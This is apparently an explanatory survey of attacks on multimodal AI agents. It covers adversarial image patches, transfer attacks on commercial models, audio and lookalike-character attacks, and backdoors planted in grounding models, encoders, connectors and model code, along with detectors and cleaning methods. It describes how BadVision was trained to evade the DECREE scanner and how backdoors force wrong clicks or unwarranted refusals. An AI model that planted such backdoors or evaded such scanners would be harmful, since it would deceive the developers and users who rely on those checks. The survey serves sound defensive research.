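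GPT-4V and GPT-4o are now old, and the rate fell quickly between them, from 67% to 31%, so 31% is not a reliable estimate for a current agent. The 92%, however, reflects a weakness in the captioner, which remains if a developer upgrades the language model but keeps the same captioner.

### Image patches and screen parsers

Computer-using agents have the same problem with anything on the screen. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a patch covering about a seventh of a screenshot, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. Their agent ran on Windows and combined OmniParser, Microsoft's screen parser, with Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight multimodal model. The patches targeted Llama 3.2 Vision, to which the attacker had white-box access.

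A patch counted as successful only if it made the model output a particular malicious program word for word, which would either exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. Patches made for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair, often worked with other requests, and never worked on other screenshots. Patches made using 12 requests and 12 screenshots together worked every time on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots when the model always chose its most likely next word. When the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, these patches worked 75% to 90% of the time.

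The team next replaced OmniParser with a parser that used GroundingDINO to find objects and Tesseract to read text. The new parser found different elements on the screen and described them differently. The same patches now succeeded in 40% to 98% of trials when the model chose the most likely word, and in 24% to 71% when it chose randomly, depending on the program and where the patch appeared. Using an unusual parser therefore gives only a little protection.

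The attack in this experiment required that the patch and the parser's boxes not overlap, so the parser read the screen correctly and the multimodal model misread the patch. The experiment therefore did not test whether one parser's mistakes carry over to another. Changing the multimodal model had a much larger effect. A patch made for three Llama 3.2 models worked on all three but failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter version without instruction training, even though the three included the instruction-trained version of the same model.

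The patches also worked in the middle of a task. When asked to summarise the latest posts on a social network, the agent opened a browser and found the site by itself. It then encountered a patch on a screen unlike those used to make the patch. The patch succeeded in 67% of trials for one program and 42% for the other, again with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Aichberger and colleagues suggest adding a verifier that sees only the user's request and the proposed action. A picture could not influence such a verifier directly, but they did not test one.

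### Transfer to closed models

Researchers began attacking commercial vision services with adversarial examples almost as soon as the services appeared. Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute for a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind and used the substitute to make adversarial examples. MetaMind's classifier misread 84% of them. Ilyas and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used queries alone to make Google's Cloud Vision service return labels they had chosen. These services assigned labels from a list, so the results are weak evidence about models that write descriptions and answer questions.

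Recent papers on closed models have settled on a common test. The attacker takes 1,000 photographs, pairs each with an unrelated target photograph, and changes every pixel value by at most 16/255. The attacker computes these changes using only public encoders. The closed model then describes both the altered photograph and the target, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.5, or in some papers at least 0.5.

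*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 15 multimodal models from seven companies. Against Claude Opus 4.6, its attack succeeded 12.3 percentage points more often than the best earlier attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 77.1% over ten commercial models, ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. On the same ten models, two attacks published in 2025 averaged 2.1% and 0.6%. The improvement comes entirely from the attacks. A supplier that tested its model only against the older attacks would have found the model almost immune.

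*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the most recent models, carried out in August 2026. The attack's success rates were 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, an average of 66.7%. The same attack had reached 69.6% on GPT-5.5 and 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8, so those two families may have become somewhat harder to fool. On Gemini 3.5 Flash it had reached 77.6%, slightly less than on its successor.

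These percentages are much easier to reach than the ones for agents. The model receives only the altered photograph and a request to describe it in no more than 25 words, with no price or product title to contradict the picture. A rating of a half means only that the two descriptions appear to share a subject, and the attacker doesn't need the model to take any action. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 38% of GPT-4o's own captions contained the attacker's message, but the attacker achieved the goal in only 19% of runs, and in 10% when the agent worked from the screenshot alone.

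In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) show an agent a screenshot of an expensive product and a cheap one and tell it to buy the cheapest. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the expensive one, which is closer to what a dishonest seller wants. Pictures altered using two open models succeeded against three older closed models in 35% to 41% of 200 scenarios, compared with 2% for unaltered pictures. Pictures altered using only one open model succeeded in 9% to 13%. The test is easier for the attacker than a complete shopping trip, because the attacker knew the page layout in advance and the agent made a single choice.

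| Study | Closed models | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, without a captioner | GPT-4o | The agent completes the attacker's goal on a live test site | 10% |
| Qian and Kang | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The agent clicks the expensive item | 35–41% |
| Nie and colleagues | Ten commercial models | The description resembles that of the target picture | 77.1% on average |
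| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | The description resembles that of the target picture | 66.7% on average |

A wrong description can still do harm because the shopping agent's language model receives only captions. Nie and colleagues also tested models as content classifiers, where an attack succeeded if the model called an unsafe picture safe. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65.7% to 1.0%. In a third test, on questions about photographs, the accuracy of six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Any wrong answer counted as a success in that test, so its definition of success is the weakest of the three.

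More reasoning before answering did not reliably protect the model. Nie and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a high reasoning setting. In one example, the model answered correctly when it responded immediately, but described the attacker's target after reasoning about the same picture. Restricting the attacker to smaller changes to the picture reduced success more. Across six models, halving the permitted change to 8/255 lowered the average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%.

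Wu and colleagues measured the 38% limit on their consistency check with the transferred attack they had in 2024. Current attacks are far better at changing what a closed model writes about a picture, so a developer who adopts the check would have to measure a new limit with a current attack on the current model.

### Why the vision encoder matters so much

An attacker who alters images using public encoders does not use the target's language model. That model receives an image only through its vision encoder, so the attack works only if the alteration affects the target's encoder in roughly the way it affected the public ones.

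Some evidence suggests that it would. Nie and colleagues compared the representations in two CLIP encoders with those in the encoders of LLaVA and InternVL 3.5, two open multimodal models. Late layers in different encoders arranged the same pictures in similar ways, and the similarity was sometimes greatest before the final layer. The team used several of these late layers to make its attack pictures, whereas most earlier attacks had used only the last.

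But encoders also differ in ways that weaken an attack. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that many earlier studies made and tested their altered pictures with the same encoder or very similar ones. The team identified the fifth of each picture that mattered most to each encoder, then measured the overlap between two encoders by dividing the area both had picked by the total area either had picked. The overlap was 0.156 for SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder, and 0.095 for SigLIP and a smaller one. Two randomly chosen fifths of a picture would overlap by about 0.11. Encoders can evidently rely on different parts of a picture and still represent it similarly, so an attack is more likely to work if it changes the parts that matter to most of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrate their changes on the objects named in a caption.

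In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied the encoder's role from the defender's side and did not test transfer to closed models. Although their attacker had LLaVA's weights and worked through the encoder and the language model together, most of the damage was present in the encoder's output. They replaced the encoder and measured how well the resulting models described pictures and answered questions about them. The table's caption score, CIDEr, is higher the more a caption overlaps with captions people wrote for the same picture. The attacked columns show results under their strongest attack, which changes pixel values by up to 8/255.

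| Encoder and training | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Correct answers, clean | Correct answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Standard CLIP, whole model trained on adversarial examples | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE, a hardened replacement for CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained from the start on adversarial examples | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
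| The same encoder, whole model also trained on adversarial examples | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE keeps its vectors close to CLIP's so that developers can put it into an existing model without retraining the rest. According to Malik and colleagues, staying close to CLIP limits how robust FARE can become. The encoder in the last two rows was trained on a very large set of pictures and captions, including attacked versions of the pictures. Training the whole model on attacked pictures while keeping standard CLIP damaged ordinary performance and gave no protection.

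Even the best of these models lost more than half its caption score under attack. Some robust encoders also read text poorly, which matters for an agent that reads prices and buttons. On questions about text in images, accuracy without an attack was 42.9% with standard CLIP, 39.0% with the encoder in the table, and 22.6% with one robust encoder later fine-tuned for image classification. Changing the encoder is a reasonable option for a developer who downloads a model and can retrain it, but a customer of a hosted service has to wait for the supplier to do so.

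Malik and colleagues added random noise to each picture just before a standard CLIP-based LLaVA processed it. The noise raised performance on attacked pictures from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, and hardly lowered performance on ordinary ones. It moved the vectors of an attacked picture back towards those of the original, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method gives no certificate of robustness, but it needs only one noisy copy of each picture instead of hundreds. It also remained effective against attackers who knew about the noise and prepared for it by averaging over many noisy versions. Malik and colleagues do not claim that it would stop an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

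Simpler filters were less effective against the newest transferred attack. Without a defence, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on a sample of 100 picture pairs, averaged over six commercial models. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood to 60.5%, and a network trained to clean pictures to 58.7%. The attack prepares the picture for changes in brightness and colour, which may help the attack survive processing.

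Qian and Kang found that having the agent check the price protected it better than any change to the encoder. In their shopping test, the attacker succeeded 82% of the time against the agent Mobile-Agent-v2. Two hardened encoders lowered this to 58% and 53%. When the agent had to verify the price separately before clicking, the attacker's success rate fell to 12%, or 9% with a hardened encoder as well. Using both measures reduced accuracy on unattacked pages from 96% to 87%. The check works because the price is written on the page and the attacker can change only the product picture. No comparable check exists for a request such as "buy the red one", where the picture is the only evidence.

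### What the cross-encoder figures can bear

Qian and Kang also tried their attack on agents with other encoders. The success rate was 82% with CLIP, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT, the encoder family used in InternVL. Qian and Kang call these numbers preliminary and indicative, so they may not be a reliable guide for developers choosing a safe encoder.

The 82% comes from an attack on the kind of encoder it was made for, while the other figures involve transfer, so some drop is to be expected even if the other encoders are no more robust. The six-point gap between SigLIP and InternViT is too small to mean much, since chance could easily produce it even with all 200 scenarios from the main test. Nie and colleagues' results don't support the order either, because InternVL, the hardest target in the first study, was nearly the easiest in theirs. Using only CLIP encoders,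 they succeeded 95.5% of the time on LLaVA 1.6, 90.4% on InternVL 3.5 and 71.4% on Gemma 3, which has a SigLIP-style encoder.

The figures do support the more modest conclusion that moving away from CLIP makes an attack prepared on CLIP less likely to work. An attacker can respond by preparing the attack on more encoders, as Jia and colleagues did when they combined three CLIP encoders with InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

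### Speech and text

Speech recognisers have similar weaknesses. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight recogniser, to search for one short sound that would suppress transcription when added to the start of any recording. A 0.64-second clip made Whisper return an empty transcript for more than 97% of speech samples. A moderation system that reads transcripts would then have no text to check, and a voice agent would behave as though the caller had said nothing.

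In *Controlling Whisper* (2024), Raina and Gales used another universal sound to make the recogniser translate speech when the developer had set it to transcribe. Such a sound works on words the attacker has never heard, so the attacker could prepare it long before a call. The attacker still has to get it into the recording, which callers can do much more easily with their own speech than with somebody else's.

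Forcing a speech recogniser to write a chosen sentence is harder, especially when the attacker lacks its weights. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) report in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that such attacks rarely transfer between large recognisers, but that recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech are an exception. The choice of pretraining can therefore expose a voice agent to attack, much as the choice of vision encoder exposes a visual agent.

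Models that take speech directly are also vulnerable. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan et al., 2025) describes sounds that made Qwen2-Audio respond as if it had heard a wake word or a command to change a calendar entry. Noise played through the air while someone else was talking to the model also made its answers worse. This matters for the hospital receptionist because the person making the noise need not be the caller. However, making one open model respond to a false command does not show that an attacker could make a commercial receptionist cancel an appointment.

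Text has a weakness that pictures and sound lack, because two strings can look identical on screen but contain different characters. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues (2021) exploited this with invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, and control codes that reorder or delete the displayed text. One such change could noticeably reduce a model's performance, and three were enough to make most of the tested models practically useless. The attacks worked on open models and on commercial services from Microsoft and Google, and required no knowledge of the models' internal workings.

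An agent developer can fix much of this without the supplier's help by removing invisible characters and control codes before the text reaches the model. Lookalike letters are harder to handle, since a shop that sells in Greece and Russia can't discard every letter outside the Latin alphabet. Boucher and colleagues also propose drawing the text as an image and reading it back with a text recogniser. The recogniser's input is then what a person would see, but this method loses some accuracy and makes the agent depend on one more perception model.

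Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked three commercial translation services whose weights were not public. They sent sentences to the services and trained their own models on the translations. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point measure of agreement with human translations. Inputs that made a copy mistranslate, leave out content or produce vulgar language often had the same effect on the service it imitated.

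The team also proposed a defence in which the supplier returns slightly different translations, chosen to mislead anyone who trains a copy on them. This made the copies less accurate and the attacks less successful, but it made the service slower and its translations somewhat worse for honest customers. Only the supplier can decide to use the defence, and an agent developer who rents the service has no simple way to tell whether it is in use.

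## Experiments on planted backdoors and on finding them

An attacker who makes adversarial examples has to rely on flaws the model already has, but a supplier, or anyone else who handles the model before the developer gets it, can add new ones. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a classifier for American road signs. It read ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a special sticker for a speed limit sign. The backdoor partly survived retraining for another task, and the trigger lowered the new classifier's accuracy by 25% on average.

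In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jia, Liu and Gong moved the backdoor into an image encoder. An encoder produces vectors instead of labels, so the attacker can't simply tie the trigger to a label. Instead, the attacker chooses a target picture *x*\* and alters the encoder *E* so that every picture *x* gets nearly the same vector as the target once it carries the trigger Δ:

*E*(*x* ⊕ Δ) ≈ *E*(*x*\*)

The symbol ⊕ means that the attacker has added the trigger to the picture. A developer who trains a classifier on top of this encoder completes the attack without knowing it. Suppose the target is a picture of a truck. The developer's clean training data include trucks, so the classifier learns to label vectors like the target's "truck". When the encoder receives a picture of a ship with the trigger, it produces a truck's vector, and the classifier labels the picture "truck" even though nobody has tampered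 with the classifier or its training data.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) built an encoder of this kind for *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, with a picture of the digit one as the target. When they trained a classifier for house numbers on it, the attack succeeded every time. They also trained classifiers for road signs and everyday objects on it, but neither had a label for the digit one, so the attacker had no wrong answer to aim for. An attacker targeting a classifier therefore has to guess which labels a future developer will use. This obstacle doesn't arise with a captioner or a grounding model, because neither has a fixed list of labels.

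### Clicks that land on the trigger

In *VisualTrap*, the clearest example for agents, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in grounding models, the components that determine where an agent clicks. When the trigger is on the screen, the model returns the trigger's location whatever the instruction was. The agent then clicks in the wrong place even when its planning component has made the right decision and described the right button.

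The trigger was a 20-by-20-pixel patch of random noise. Ye and colleagues trained the models on about 65,000 grounding examples, 6,551 of them poisoned. They suggest that the attacker might be an insider at the supplier, someone who got poisoned examples into a public dataset, or a supplier who releases the finished model. The attacker also has to get the trigger onto the user's screen, for instance in a product picture, profile photograph or video thumbnail. A dishonest seller could then draw a shopping agent's clicks to their own blanket when the agent was trying to open a cheaper one.

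For Qwen2-VL-7B, an open-weight multimodal model, the team poisoned the vision part while keeping the language part frozen. The resulting model found the right element on 79.7% of clean screens, compared with 79.0% for a model trained without poison, so a standard test would have given a developer no reason to prefer the clean model. With the trigger on the screen, the poisoned model returned the trigger's location 95.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the clean model.

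Many developers train a downloaded model further on their own tasks. Ye and colleagues did this with clean data using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also built agents without further training, in which GPT-4o planned each step and the grounding model located its target. The table gives the attack success rates for Qwen2-VL-7B.

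| Test | Clean model | Language part poisoned | Vision part poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding alone | 2.0% | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| Phone tasks, after clean fine-tuning | 0.8–2.6% | 50.0–60.9% | 82.5–90.7% |
| Web tasks, after clean fine-tuning | 5.7% | 79.1–82.9% | 97.2–98.6% |
| GPT-4o as planner, web | 6.5% | 56.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o as planner, desktop | 5.5% | 24.1% | 39.0% |

The backdoor survived best in the vision part. On the phone shopping tasks, the fine-tuned agent with a poisoned vision part completed 61.1% of steps correctly when there was no trigger, the same share as the clean agent. In one example, the agent was supposed to search eBay for a MacBook and ignore the cookie notice. The team put a trigger on the "Accept All" button, and the agent clicked the button.

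The desktop result is much weaker, and Ye and colleagues think screen resolution may be the reason. The desktop screenshots were far larger than those used in training, and a multimodal model shrinks large pictures before processing them, which distorts a small patch. The attack still worked when the team scaled pictures by factors between 0.5 and 2. They also acknowledge that LoRA is a mild test of whether the backdoor survives retraining. A developer with the resources to retrain every weight might erase it, which the team did not try.

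The attack also worked on other models. Its success rate was 94.0% on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the vision part poisoned, and 61.8% on LLaVA-NeXT, which the team had trained too briefly to locate elements well even on clean screens. With the share of poisoned examples halved to 5%, the success rate was still nearly 90%.

### A backdoor in a shared encoder

VisualTrap affects agents built on one grounding model, but an attacker who alters a vision encoder can reach every multimodal model that includes it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes such an attack, called BadVision. The attacker alters a public encoder and publishes the altered copy. The attacker needs about 5,000 ordinary pictures, which don't have to resemble the encoder's original training data, and doesn't need to know anything about the models that developers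 will build.

The trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. When the pattern is present, the encoder produces nearly the same vectors as it would for the attacker's target picture, and the language model fluently describes the target. In one example, the model described a street scene with a bus as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. It can also answer follow-up questions about the false scene, because all the information it receives about the picture is false.

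Liu and Zhang altered the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and the EVA encoder in MiniGPT-4, another open multimodal model. They counted an attack as successful if the caption included the main subject of the target, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The success rate was 100% for LLaVA and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4 across five sets of pictures. The altered CLIP encoder also worked without further changes in a larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Preparing it took eight hours and 27 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a small group could easily manage.

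A planted backdoor gives the attacker one pattern that works on any picture, which ordinary adversarial examples provide less reliably. Liu and Zhang tried to find such a pattern for the unaltered encoders, with the same limit on pixel changes. Their attempts succeeded on 10% to 53% of pictures with CLIP, depending on the dataset, and on at most 3% with EVA.

Without the trigger, LLaVA answered 78.4% of questions about pictures correctly, down from 78.5%, and its caption score fell from 91.2 to 86.6. A developer who measured both encoders might notice the drop in the caption score, but it is too small to suggest sabotage. When the team adapted the older BadEncoder attack to CLIP, LLaVA's caption score fell to 3.5 without a trigger, so even a basic test would have revealed a problem.

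However, Liu and Zhang found that processing a picture as it spreads online can destroy the trigger pattern, and they leave the design of a sturdier trigger to later work. A shop that resizes and recompresses its sellers' photographs may therefore get some unintended protection.

### Backdoors in the connector

A connector sits between the vision encoder and the language model. It is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. In LLaVA-1.5 it has about 21 million parameters, far less than 1% of the language model's size. Developers sometimes get the connector separately, and LLaVA's team publishes connector weights for reuse.

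Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the connector in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*. The victim downloads the encoder and language model from the official sources but uses a connector supplied by the attacker, who later submits pictures or sounds to the finished system. If the connector's output vectors for an input fall in a particular region and the accompanying prompt also matches, the language model writes "This is a backdoor".

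Because pictures and sounds pass through the same connector, a backdoor planted with one can be triggered by the other. In PandaGPT, an open multimodal model, a backdoor was planted with a single picture and 49 variants of it. Altered pictures triggered it 99.5% of the time, and altered sounds triggered it 99.2% of the time. Pictures triggered a backdoor planted with sound less often, in 74.5% of trials. The model never produced the backdoor's target sentence in response to unaltered inputs.

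The attacker gains less from supplying the connector than these rates suggest. When Wang and colleagues optimised inputs against a connector without a backdoor, the model wrote the target sentence for 81.5% of pictures and 98.5% of sounds. The backdoor added 18 percentage points for pictures and less than one for sounds. It does let the attacker prepare inputs on their own copy, without feedback from the deployed system. The highest rates for pictures also required changes of up to 32/255, four times BadVision's limit. At that limit, 8/255, the picture backdoor still worked 92.5% of the time.

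### Backdoors in the model's code

Developers usually think of a downloaded model as a file of numbers, but it also needs code that specifies how to use those numbers. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in that code. Their paper, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, describes a small addition at one layer of the network:

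*h̃* = *h* + *s* · *T*(*x*)

Here *h* is the layer's normal output for the input *x*, *T*(*x*) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and *s* is a fixed vector that pushes the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants. Without the trigger, the added term is zero, so the model computes the same output as the original.

The attacker has to control the code that a developer downloads with the model, but not the training data, the learned weights or the developer's system. An attacker can do this by publishing a model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, which lets suppliers distribute custom code. The user permits this code to run through a setting called trust_remote_code. Established models from Microsoft and Salesforce need the same permission, so a request for it does not look suspicious.

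Briglia and colleagues tested backdoors that cause several kinds of misbehaviour in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. With the trigger present, the models refused harmless questions at least 98.7% of the time and called harmful pictures harmless every time. In another test, the models identified cars of other makes as BMWs almost every time, which is close to what a dishonest seller would want from a captioner.

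Some of the triggers were poor choices for a real attacker. The refusal backdoor responded to the word "image" and the brand backdoor to the word "car", so a developer who tested either model with a few natural questions would probably have set off its backdoor. Other tests used a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin "o", which an ordinary test would almost never include. If the developer can remove lookalike letters from the text, doing so would disable that trigger.

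The four attacks require control of different parts of the supply chain:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| VisualTrap | A share of the grounding model's training data, or the released model | A small patch of noise on the screen |
| BadVision | The published vision encoder | A faint pattern over the whole picture |
| Poisoned connector | The connector alone | A specially altered picture or sound, with a matching prompt |
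| Architectural backdoor | The code distributed with the model | A chosen word or character in the text |

All four teams built the compromised models themselves, and none found one in the wild. Wang and colleagues worked on their own machines and uploaded nothing to public sites, while Briglia and colleagues kept their altered LLaVA in a private repository. The success rates therefore apply after a developer has installed the attacker's component, and they do not measure how often that happens. Reports of poisoned weights in real use are rare.

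### Searching an encoder for its trigger

Before 2023, the usual way to look for a backdoor was to scan a classifier one label at a time. For each label, the scanner searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to every picture. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target.

Feng and colleagues tried two such scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on the classifiers they had built on their poisoned encoder. Both flagged the house-number classifier, whose labels included the attacker's target, but not the other two. Neural Cleanse, for example, scored the house-number classifier 2.18, above its alarm threshold of 2, and the others 1.23 and 1.49. A developer whose labels don't include the attacker's target would therefore have concluded that the encoder was sound and passed it on to someone whose labels do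 include it.

Another approach trains a detector on many examples of clean and backdoored models. One such method would need 2,048 encoders of each kind. Feng and colleagues say that making a single backdoored encoder takes 48 hours, so making the backdoored ones alone would take one machine about 11 years.

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, examines the encoder directly and needs no labels. It relies on a side effect of the attack, which makes the encoder give nearly the same vector to every picture with the trigger, whereas a clean encoder gives different pictures different vectors. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Adding the trigger raised the average similarity between pictures from 0.22 to only 0.29 in their clean encoder, but from 0.24 to 0.99 in the backdoored one.

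DECREE doesn't know the trigger, so it searches for one in these steps:

1. It starts with a random pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A pixel *x* becomes (1 − *m*)*x* + *mt*.
2. It adds the pattern to a batch of ordinary pictures, runs them through the encoder and calculates how similar the resulting vectors are.
3. It adjusts the pattern and mask to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above a set level.
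4. It divides the size of the final mask by the largest possible size. A result below 0.1 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

The reasoning behind the last step is that almost any encoder will give different pictures the same vector if the same pattern covers most of each one, but only a backdoored encoder should do so when the pattern is small. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders and report consistently high accuracy, even with little or no access to the original training data.

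DECREE assumes that one fixed trigger works on every picture. This isn't true of the signature-based backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, because each input needs its own signature. DECREE missed BadVision even though that attack uses the same trigger on every picture.

### How BadVision avoided detection

Liu and Zhang designed their attack with DECREE in mind. They observed that planting a backdoor usually makes an encoder oversensitive, so that many small patterns besides the real trigger push pictures towards the same vector. DECREE can detect the backdoor by finding any of these patterns, even if it doesn't find the attacker's trigger.

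They therefore trained the encoder to respond only to its own trigger. During training, they repeatedly searched for the kind of pattern DECREE would find, and taught the encoder to treat pictures with that pattern just as a clean encoder would. The final CLIP encoder scored 0.220 on DECREE's scale, while the clean one scored 0.223. These scores are too close for any alarm level to catch the backdoored encoder without also flagging clean ones.

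Without this extra training, the same attack scored 0.051 and DECREE would have caught it. DECREE also caught BadEncoder in both CLIP and EVA. The detector therefore works against attackers who don't know about it or don't try to evade it. Liu and Zhang needed 5,000 pictures to make an encoder that both followed the target closely and passed the scan, and 3,000 or fewer were not enough.

They tested only one detector, DECREE, because they judged that the others could not work without a list of labels. A future scanner may detect BadVision, but a clean scan of an encoder today mainly rules out careless attackers.

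### The problem of false alarms

From 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, also funded research on detecting backdoors through a programme called TrojAI. The US standards institute, NIST, prepared collections of clean and backdoored models and scored how well each team's detector told them apart. The first collection that teams received for building their detectors contained 1,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored.

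An even split of clean and backdoored models is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't reflect the mix of models that developers download. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. With an even split, nine alarms in ten are correct. If only one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A developer would soon stop investigating the alarms or would reject many clean models. A detector for everyday use needs a very low false-alarm rate, even if that means missing more backdoors.

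### Reading the code and watching the model run

An architectural backdoor sits in the downloaded code, where anyone can read it, so it should be easier to find than one hidden in millions of weights. Briglia and colleagues tested this with 14 machine learning practitioners: ten doctoral students, three people from industry and one master's student. Each received clean and backdoored versions of the files that define Qwen3-VL and BLIP, an older captioning and retrieval model. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each backdoored file.

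For the first 15 minutes, the reviewers were asked only to choose the version they preferred and explain why. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP. They gave reasons such as coding style and what looked like extra features, and nobody raised a security concern. The team then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One reviewer found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several marked harmless code as suspicious.

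One success in 14 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about a third, and Briglia and colleagues treat the study as qualitative. The reviewers had very little time, and few were security specialists. But they already had the right files, which a real developer would first have to find in the repository. A professional auditor with a week would probably do better. The study is a fair test of the quick look a developer might take before installing a model.

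The team also built an automatic audit that measures how much the model's internal vectors change from each layer to the next as the model runs. It does not analyse the code, although the team presents it as a way to inspect the model's logic. A detector trained only on clean inputs learns the normal pattern of change. The backdoor disturbs this pattern by adding its vector at one layer, and the detector raises an alarm. It then tries to identify the word that contributed most to the alarm, which can reveal the trigger.

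| Measure | BLIP, retrieval | Qwen3-VL, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs caught | 92.4% | 100% |
| False alarms on clean inputs | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger correctly identified as the main cause | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Alarm stopped when the identified word was removed or corrected | 87.8% | 98.2% |

Recovering the trigger is the most useful part, because the developer can test it. If the same odd character keeps causing alarms, the developer can put it into new prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. Without this check, the false alarms would be hard to manage. At the rate measured for BLIP, 100,000 clean queries would produce 9,930 of them.

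The audit has two larger limitations. It can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can't rule out a backdoor before release. It also requires the model's internal vectors, which a customer of a hosted service never sees. Briglia and colleagues add that an attacker who knew about the audit could spread the change over several layers to make each disturbance smaller, but they did not test this.

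### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

If detectors are unreliable, a developer might instead try to clean every downloaded model. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean data, in the hope that this overwrites the planted behaviour. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that seem inactive or suspicious, and sometimes retrains the rest. The studies above tested both methods, with mostly discouraging results.

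| Backdoor and cleaning method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTrap, language part: clean data equal to 30% of the original training set | 80% | 40% | Not reported |
| VisualTrap, vision part: clean data equal to 50% of the original training set | Over 90% | Little change | Not reported |
| BadVision: 30,000 clean pictures, three passes | 100% | 94% | Not reported |
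| Poisoned connector: 20 passes over clean data | 99.5% | 81.0% | Caption quality 0.185 to 0.188 |
| Poisoned connector: 30% pruned | 99.5% | 96.2% | Caption quality 0.185 to 0.171 |
| Poisoned connector: 40% pruned | 99.5% | 4.0% | Caption quality 0.185 to 0.165 |

The connector figures are for altered pictures. For sounds, 20 passes of fine-tuning barely changed the attack's success rate, leaving it at 99.2%, while pruning 40% of the connector reduced it to 15.0%.

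Fine-tuning on clean data does little to remove a backdoor because the data never contain the trigger. Training corrects a model's mistakes on the training examples, and a backdoored model makes few mistakes on clean ones. The planted behaviour fades only if changes made for other reasons happen to disturb it.

Pruning 40% of the connector removed most of the backdoor but lowered caption quality by about a tenth, which some developers would accept. It is hard to know how much to prune, since pruning 30% had almost no effect on the backdoor. Wang and colleagues could see the difference because they had the attacker's inputs. A developer without those inputs would see caption quality of 0.171 in one case and 0.165 in the other, and couldn't tell from either score whether the backdoor was gone.

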